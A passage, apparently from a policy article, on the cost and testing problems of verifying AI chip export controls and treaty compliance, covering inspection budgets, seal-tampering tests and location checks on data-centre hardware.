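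Cost is a more immediate problem for American export controls. The US government has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to be short of resources even if Congress grants the full amount. They would therefore use timing as a first check and send inspectors mainly to high-risk sites or where something looks wrong. Even permanent inspection might be affordable relative to the price of the hardware. Five inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, about 0.3% of the price of 10,000 H100s.

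The lack of testing is a harder objection to answer. The Los Alamos team found practical attacks on hundreds of seals that people had trusted, and data-centre equipment will need the same kind of hostile testing before a treaty can depend on it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that location checks could be tried out in export enforcement. But success against smugglers would be only a partial test, because a smuggler has to avoid making inspectors suspicious, while a government can refuse them entry or disconnect the trusted servers.
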